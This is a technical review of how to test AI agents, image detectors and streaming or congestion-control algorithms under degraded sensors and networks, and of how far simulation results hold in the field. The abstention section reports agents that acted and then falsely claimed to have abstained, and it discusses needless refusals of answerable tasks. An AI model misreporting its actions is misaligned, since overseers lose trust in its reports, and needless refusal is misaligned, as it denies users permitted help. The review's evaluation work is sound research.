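The two leaders got nearly equal scores in different ways:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
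| Acted when it should | 90.5% | 76.5% |
| Abstained when it should | 65.4% | 79.0% |
| Both halves of a pair correct | 59.5% | 59.4% |

Pairing removes the reward for blanket refusal, but it treats complete and incomplete tasks as equally common. If only 5% of real requests were incomplete, Gemini would respond correctly to 89% of requests and Opus to 77%. Opus would do better only if more than about half of the requests were incomplete, or if a wrong action were far worse than a needless refusal. With 5% incomplete requests, a wrong action would have to be about 20 times as bad.

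Testers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable tasks on which the agent abstains, and the needless abstention rate is the share of answerable tasks on which it abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues also report precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, but precision depends on the mix of tasks. An agent with 60% recall and a 10% needless abstention rate has a precision of 86% if half the tasks are unanswerable, but only 24% if 5% are.

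Some agents decline a task only after they have acted on it. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which agents should have abstained, they took the action and then claimed to have abstained. A test that checked only the final message would have counted these runs as successes.

### Blurring a camera

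Degraded sensors lose information gradually. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is free software that adds blur, haze, noise and other defects to existing images. Its developer describes the procedure in Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. In a webinar with the same title, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) apply it to a model that detects objects in aerial photographs.

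A tester who wants to know how haze affects such a detector would proceed as follows:

1. Run the detector on the original images, where people have already marked every vehicle.
2. Add haze of a fixed strength to every image and run the detector again.
3. Repeat this for a range of strengths, with the same images and the same seed for any random noise.
4. Plot the share of vehicles found, and the number of false detections, against the strength of the haze.

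The marks from the clear images are still correct after a tester adds haze, because haze doesn't change where the vehicles appear in the image. Lens distortion shifts them, so a tester who adds it also has to move the marks.

When haze is thick enough, the image no longer contains usable information about the vehicle, so missing it does not indicate a flaw in the detector. In the usual model of haze, a fraction $t$ of the light from the scene reaches the camera, so the difference in brightness between a car and the road is also multiplied by $t$. Suppose this difference is 0.1 in clear air, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sensor adds random noise of 0.02 to each pixel. Averaging over a car that covers 100 pixels reduces the noise to 0.002.

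| Light that gets through | Difference between car and road | Difference divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.5 |

At 10%, a person may not be able to see the car, but a good detector could still find it. At 1%, the noise is larger than the signal, so the system should report low confidence, move closer or use another sensor.

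After adding haze to a photograph, the tester has to add fresh sensor noise. The photograph already contains noise, but the haze weakens that noise along with the car's contrast. Without fresh noise, a detector could undo most of the haze by stretching the contrast, which wouldn't work on a truly hazy day.

Counting only missed objects can understate the damage, because noise can also cause false detections, like the ghost vehicles on the simulated highway.

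### Confidence as information shrinks

As an agent loses information, its stated confidence should fall at the same rate as its chance of being right. The dispatch test, with its two crews and three stations, makes this easy to check. The tester can hide some of the reports, delete the old ones and withhold any indication of how large outages usually are.

With one report hidden, the agent knows which of the other two stations is worse off. It should send one crew there and the other to the station whose report is hidden, a choice that is right two times in three. With two or three reports hidden, it can only guess, and is right one time in three.

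| Reports hidden | Best possible chance of success without asking | Overconfidence of an agent that always states 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None (10 points too low) |
| One | 67% | 23 points |
| Two or three | 33% | 57 points |

The last column assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice each time, so a real agent's overconfidence could be worse.

Overconfidence also leads an agent to ask too few questions. Suppose that a wrong choice leaves homes without power for an extra hour, and that calling a station takes ten minutes. With one report hidden, the agent has a one-in-three chance of choosing wrongly, so the call saves 20 minutes on average and the agent should make it. An agent that believes it is 90% likely to be right expects the call to save only 6 minutes, so it sends the crews without calling.

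## Whether results from simulation hold in the field

A power company that has tested its dispatch agent in a simulator still needs to know how the agent will perform in a real storm. Researchers have rarely measured the same AI system both in simulation and in the field. The best comparisons come from programs that control internet traffic and video streaming, because the programs run constantly and are easy to score.

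### Matching an emulator to a real path

A congestion controller is the rule a computer follows to decide how fast to send data over the internet. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills up queues and causes delay and loss. *Pantheon* (Yan, Ma and colleagues, 2018) tested about a dozen controllers for more than a year between computers on wired and wireless networks, in countries such as Colombia, India and Nepal.

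No controller was best everywhere. One controller, PCC, had a delay 20 times the lowest on a mobile path from Brazil to Colombia, but had the lowest delay on a mobile path in California. Rankings also changed with the direction the data travelled and from day to day, so a field test on a single path can be misleading too.

The researchers then built emulators to imitate particular network paths. Each had five settings: link speed, travel delay, queue size, the share of packets lost at random, and whether packets arrived at regular or random intervals. A program tried many combinations of settings, ran every controller on each, and kept the one where the controllers' throughput (data delivered per second) and delay came closest to those on the real path.

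The remaining error averaged about 17%, from 12.7% on a wired path to 25.1% on a mobile one. For a wired path to China, the researchers added the settings one at a time:

| Settings in the emulator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Speed only | 211.8% |
| Speed and delay | 189.7% |
| Speed, delay and queue size | 32.3% |
| Speed, delay, queue size and random loss | 17.7% |

The queue made by far the largest difference, probably because it makes delay depend on how fast the controller sends. Yan and colleagues argue that adding settings could make an emulator worse, because the search might fit noise in the measurements. When they left one controller out of the calibration, the emulator still predicted that controller's performance to within about 20%.

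An error of that size doesn't matter when two controllers' delays differ by a factor of 20, but it can hide a difference of 10%. The calibration also used averages over 30-second runs, so an emulator could match them well and still omit the hour-long outages that appear in incident records.

The researchers also trained Indigo, a neural-network controller, entirely in emulators. On two real wired paths, no other controller beat it on both throughput and delay, and a version trained without the calibrated emulators did worse. According to its website, Pantheon no longer runs experiments.

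### A trial with real viewers

Several of the same researchers then ran a much larger field test, described in *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020). They set up Puffer, a free website that streams live American television. Puffer divides video into two-second pieces and stores each in ten versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. An algorithm picks which version of the next piece to send, and the video stalls if that version is too large for the connection.

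Puffer assigned each session to an algorithm at random, without telling the viewer which. In about a year, 63,508 people watched a total of 38.6 years of video. The main experiment compared five algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | A neural network predicts download times and a conventional planner decides | 0.13% | 16.64 |
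| MPC-HM | The same planner, with a simple average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | A simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | A neural network trained in simulation decides | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | A more cautious planner | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve's developers had found that it beat BBA and both planners in emulation and in smaller tests on real networks. On Puffer, BBA delivered better picture quality than Pensieve. BBA also stalled slightly more, but each stall measurement was uncertain by about 15%, so that difference could be due to chance.

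To test the effect of training in emulation, the researchers trained a second copy of Fugu in an emulator that replayed recorded speeds of American home connections. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than every other algorithm, although the same design did very well when trained on data from real viewers.

Indigo may have fared better because its training included emulators matched to real paths. The recordings used for the second Fugu had a markedly different range of speeds from Puffer's connections. Retraining Pensieve on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers helped, but it still performed significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Indigo's success is weaker evidence than the second Fugu's failure because Indigo was tested on only a handful of wired paths.

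Yan and colleagues calculated that a field test needs about two years' worth of video to reliably detect a 15% difference between two algorithms, because stalls are rare and connections vary so much. An emulator can remove much of this random variation by giving both algorithms identical conditions. But if the emulator is inaccurate, repeating the test makes the result more precise without correcting the error.

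### Why replaying a recording can mislead

A recorded speed depends partly on what the recorded program was doing. Suppose a link can carry 8 megabits per second, but every download loses half a second before it reaches full speed. A piece of video with $s$ megabits then takes

$$0.5 + \frac{s}{8} \text{ seconds}$$

A cautious streaming algorithm downloads a 2-megabit piece of video in 0.75 seconds, so the recorded speed is 2.7 megabits per second. A tester then replays that recording to evaluate a bolder algorithm, which downloads 16-megabit pieces. Each download takes 6 seconds in the replay but would take 2.5 on the real link. If each piece lasts 4 seconds, the simulated viewer soon runs out of video, while the real viewer builds up a reserve.

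*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) found this kind of bias in Puffer's data. Viewers assigned to different algorithms had different recorded speeds, although random assignment should have given each group the same mix of connections. The researchers used this expected similarity between groups to correct the bias. Their program estimates the hidden state of each connection and is trained until a second neural network can't predict from those estimates which algorithm made the recording. The program can then predict the speed a new algorithm would have achieved on the same connection.

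The CausalSim paper tested its method by hiding one algorithm's results and predicting them from recordings of the other algorithms. CausalSim's predictions of time spent stalled were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for an ordinary replay.

The researchers also used both simulators to tune an older algorithm, BOLA1. The ordinary replay predicted that the tuned version would stall 34% more than BBA, while CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the tuned version. When they ran the tuned version on Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more, so only CausalSim had ranked the two correctly. However, CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial, which most testers of agents don't have, and it got the order wrong for two algorithms that performed almost equally.

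On mobile networks, replay can also make a system look too good. A 5G base station divides its capacity among users many times a second, giving more to those with more data waiting. *CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) compared a live 5G network with an emulator that replays recordings. The recording tool sends as much data as it can, so the base station gives it a large share. The replay offers that same share to any program under test, however little data the program has waiting.

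In one experiment, a video player competed with a download that always had data waiting. In the replay, the player received about half the capacity and chose the highest resolution. On the live network, the base station gave most of the capacity to the download, and the player chose a much lower resolution. In another experiment, a congestion controller called Copa achieved only 15 megabits per second on a network with 270 available. The replay overestimated Copa's speed about fourfold.

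ns-3, a more detailed simulator, had the opposite problem, predicting much lower speeds than the live network delivered even with matching radio settings. It models the whole mobile system but uses a textbook rule for sharing capacity. Wan and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the real base station's decisions. Compared with the best existing emulators, this cut the error by 55% for web-page loading times and 51% for delay in online games, so nearly half the error remained.

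The direction of the error depends on the system and the recording, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed safety margin.

Some researchers take an intermediate step between simulation and the field by testing real software over an emulated network. *ReForge* (2026) describes how streaming rules revised by language models were tested in a real video player in a web browser. The link was emulated on one machine, with no added delay or packet loss. This kind of test can reveal mistakes in the simulated player, such as a wrong assumption about how much video it stores, but not mistakes in the simulated network.

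### Other places and later years

Field results can hold for years in one place but fail in another. Fugu's developers retrained it every day on recent data and kept one version from February 2019 unchanged. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that over almost three years, the retrained version had only 0.17% better picture quality and spent only 4.17% less time stalled than the unchanged one.

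Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, tested Puffer's algorithms internationally, using servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and 11,156 paid viewers in 93 countries. Two newer algorithms, Maguro and Unagi, had been trained to choose video versions in simulations based on Puffer's recordings, and both had beaten Fugu on Puffer. In the new test, they stalled 3.8 and 3.6 times as much as Fugu, respectively. BBA, which had come last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu.

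The new test also has weaknesses, since it collected only 510 hours of video and the average viewer watched for less than three minutes. A fourfold difference may be large enough to show up in so little data, but the apparent tie between BBA and Fugu is much less certain. Short sessions also give more weight to the first few seconds, when an algorithm has little information about the connection.

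The unchanged version of Fugu stalled about half as much in February 2025 as it had six years earlier. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that Puffer's audience has become easier to serve because viewers with poor connections gave up. Faster home internet could also explain the drop. Either way, a system can appear to become more reliable in the field without being changed.

### The missing tests of agents and robots

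No published study or report of a military or emergency exercise appears to compare the same language-model agents under matching impairments in a simulator and over a real degraded link. The grid-world robots existed only in simulation. CooperScene came closer by measuring how long real car radios took to deliver data, but it calculated the effect on detection afterwards from recorded scenes.

The video results only partly apply to agents. A video stream can use much of a home connection's capacity, so its behaviour affects the speed it gets. A booking agent sends a few short requests to a service with thousands of other customers, so it barely changes the load. Replaying a recorded sequence of delays may be accurate enough for one such agent, but it would not be for hundreds of agents that retry at the same moment, or for a fleet of taxis that shares one help line.

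### What military tests can still support

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods can back up such promises. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and from NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agents weaken all eight:

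| What testers usually assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent combines tools in ways nobody listed |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system's connections stay the same after approval | The agent may gain new tools or helper agents |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Early differences affect every later step |
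| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Stored memories change behaviour without a new version |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | One agent's unpredictable output is another's input |
| A person can understand the system and step in | The agent may act too fast, or produce too much to review |

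One scenario shows how a test result can stop being valid without anyone noticing. An agent tracks ships for a naval task group and keeps its notes when one officer hands over to the next. The notes mix sightings with the agent's own guesses, so after several shifts the agent may behave differently from when it passed the test. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new test.

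The second assumption matters less for an overall score than the table might suggest. If testers cut off a radar and the agent consults another source, the agent's choice of source is part of the effect they want to measure. They can still compare success with and without the radar, but they can't tell how much of the difference came from the missing radar data and how much from the replacement source.

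Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable, but that testers could support narrower ones as methods mature. They set out ten:

- **About what the system does:** The agent has a defined role and defined conditions. Testers can recognise a bad plan from its steps even if the final answer looks fine. Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they happen.
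- **About change over time:** Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They can trace it to a cause, and corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information quickly enough for the mission.
- **About teams of agents:** Testers can measure how far the team departs from what tests of its members predicted. They can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its source, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team.

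A narrow claim about the dispatch agent might be that it sends the crews correctly in 75% to 85% of runs when there are three stations, brief faults affect up to 20% of calls, and its memory starts empty. The claim would not cover an agent that carries notes from ten earlier storms. To keep the claim current, the company could save an unchanged copy of the tested agent, as the review suggests, and give both versions a sample of new requests to see how far the working agent has drifted.

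The review's argument is mostly theoretical, because its researchers inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods and did not test any agents. Secret programmes may already have solutions, and public documents may leave out much of what experienced testers do. The experiments on language-model agents support some of the review's points, especially those about variation between runs, but nobody has measured how quickly a test result for a military agent goes out of date.

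### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup plans as one option, but sets no fault rate that a system must withstand. Under the original Act, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to 16 months. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it would not govern the agents in the military review.

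American guidance more directly addresses whether results carry over. In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use and to document how far their results generalise. The framework doesn't specify how similar the conditions must be. For military systems, Richard and colleagues cite a warning in 2024 guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office that an assembled system can behave in ways testers can't trace to any one part.

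*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, recommends injecting faults at least once a month. For each scenario, developers should write down in advance which backup should take over, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Operations staff should also practise responding to deliberate failures every quarter.

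AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* adds a failure that most of the experiments on agents leave out. Every tool may be working, but the business process around them has changed, for example because an approval is late or another team has altered a form. The page also recommends turning each real incident into a permanent test.

Written pass marks make it harder to explain away a bad result. But AWS gives no evidence that monthly tests are frequent enough, and it recommends a fault-injection service that it sells. It also advises developers to run these tests outside the live system, unlike Netflix's engineers, who argued that no test copy fully reproduces the live system. A company could follow all of AWS's advice and still not know whether its test environment predicts real performance. Adding real incidents to the tests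 helps with failures that have already happened.

### Simple or realistic simulations

Simple simulations make causes easier to identify. If a tester changes only the length of bursts and an agent's success falls, the change in length caused the fall. In a detailed copy of a mobile network, changing one setting may alter queues, delays and losses together. Simple simulations also need little enough computation to run the thousands of times required to detect small differences. Pantheon's emulators predicted real performance fairly well with only five settings.

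Supporters of realism can point to Puffer, where rankings from an emulator did not hold outside it, and to the live 5G experiments, where replay overestimated one controller's speed fourfold. Knowing exactly why an agent failed in a simulator is of little practical use if that cause rarely occurs in the field.

The network evidence suggests that detail matters less in a simulation than including the parts that react to the system under test. ns-3 modelled far more of the mobile network than Pantheon's emulators would have, but its sharing rule was wrong. In Pantheon, adding a queue reduced the error more than all the other additions combined.

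For agents, the most important reaction to simulate may be how a service responds to retries. An agent that retries immediately may outperform one that waits when each runs alone, but do worse when 500 copies share a busy service. The simple simulation is probably enough for a tester who plans to deploy one agent, but deploying 500 requires testing against a simulated service with a queue.

To determine how agents handle silent faults, testers need to know how often real tools return wrong or incomplete answers and what those answers look like. A more realistic network simulation, such as one with a better radio model, cannot provide this information, and neither can the existing bug reports.

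### Predicting the field before measuring it

Researchers could test the two views by having each kind of simulation predict an agent's degradation curve before anyone measures it in the field. The dispatch task would suit such a study because the stations, homes and crews could stay simulated, so that mistakes harm nobody, while the agent's calls travel over real mobile links in places with poor coverage.

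The researchers would measure those links for a few weeks, then use the measurements to set up a simple simulator with independent faults and a realistic one with bursts, queues and a service that slows down under load. They would use each simulator to predict the success rates of several agents at five levels of link quality. They would publish the predictions before the field runs so that they couldn't adjust the simulators to fit the results.

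Researchers cannot set the severity in the field, so they would have to measure it. A separate device could send small test requests and record the share that fail or arrive too late. The requests should resemble the agent's own, because flooding the link would change how the base station treats the device. The agents should take turns in random order at the same place and hour, using the same version of the model throughout.

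With $J$ levels of link quality, the average error of a simulator's predictions is

$$E = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|P_{\text{predicted}}(\sigma_j) - P_{\text{field}}(\sigma_j)\right|$$

The results for one agent might look like this:

| Share of test requests that fail | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator's prediction | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 11.4 points |
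| Realistic simulator's prediction | 90% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 25% | 2.8 points |
| Measured in the field | 88% | 84% | 72% | 41% | 20% | |

In this invented example, both simulators are accurate up to 20%, but only the realistic one predicts the collapse. A company whose links are rarely worse than that could use the simple one. The researchers should also check whether each simulator ranks the agents correctly, since a company choosing between two agents may care more about their order than their exact scores.

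Measuring a success rate near 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 independent runs, or roughly 4,900 for four agents at five levels. If the link is at its worst only 2% of the time, getting 246 runs in those conditions by chance would take about 12,300 runs per agent, so the researchers would have to test where connections are poor and at busy hours. Runs during the same outage are not independent, so the analysis should treat each outage as a single group.

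Good predictions in one region could depend on something specific to that region, as Maguro's and Unagi's success on Puffer apparently depended on something specific to Puffer. The researchers should take both simulators to a second region, adjust only the link measurements, and publish new predictions before running any agents there.
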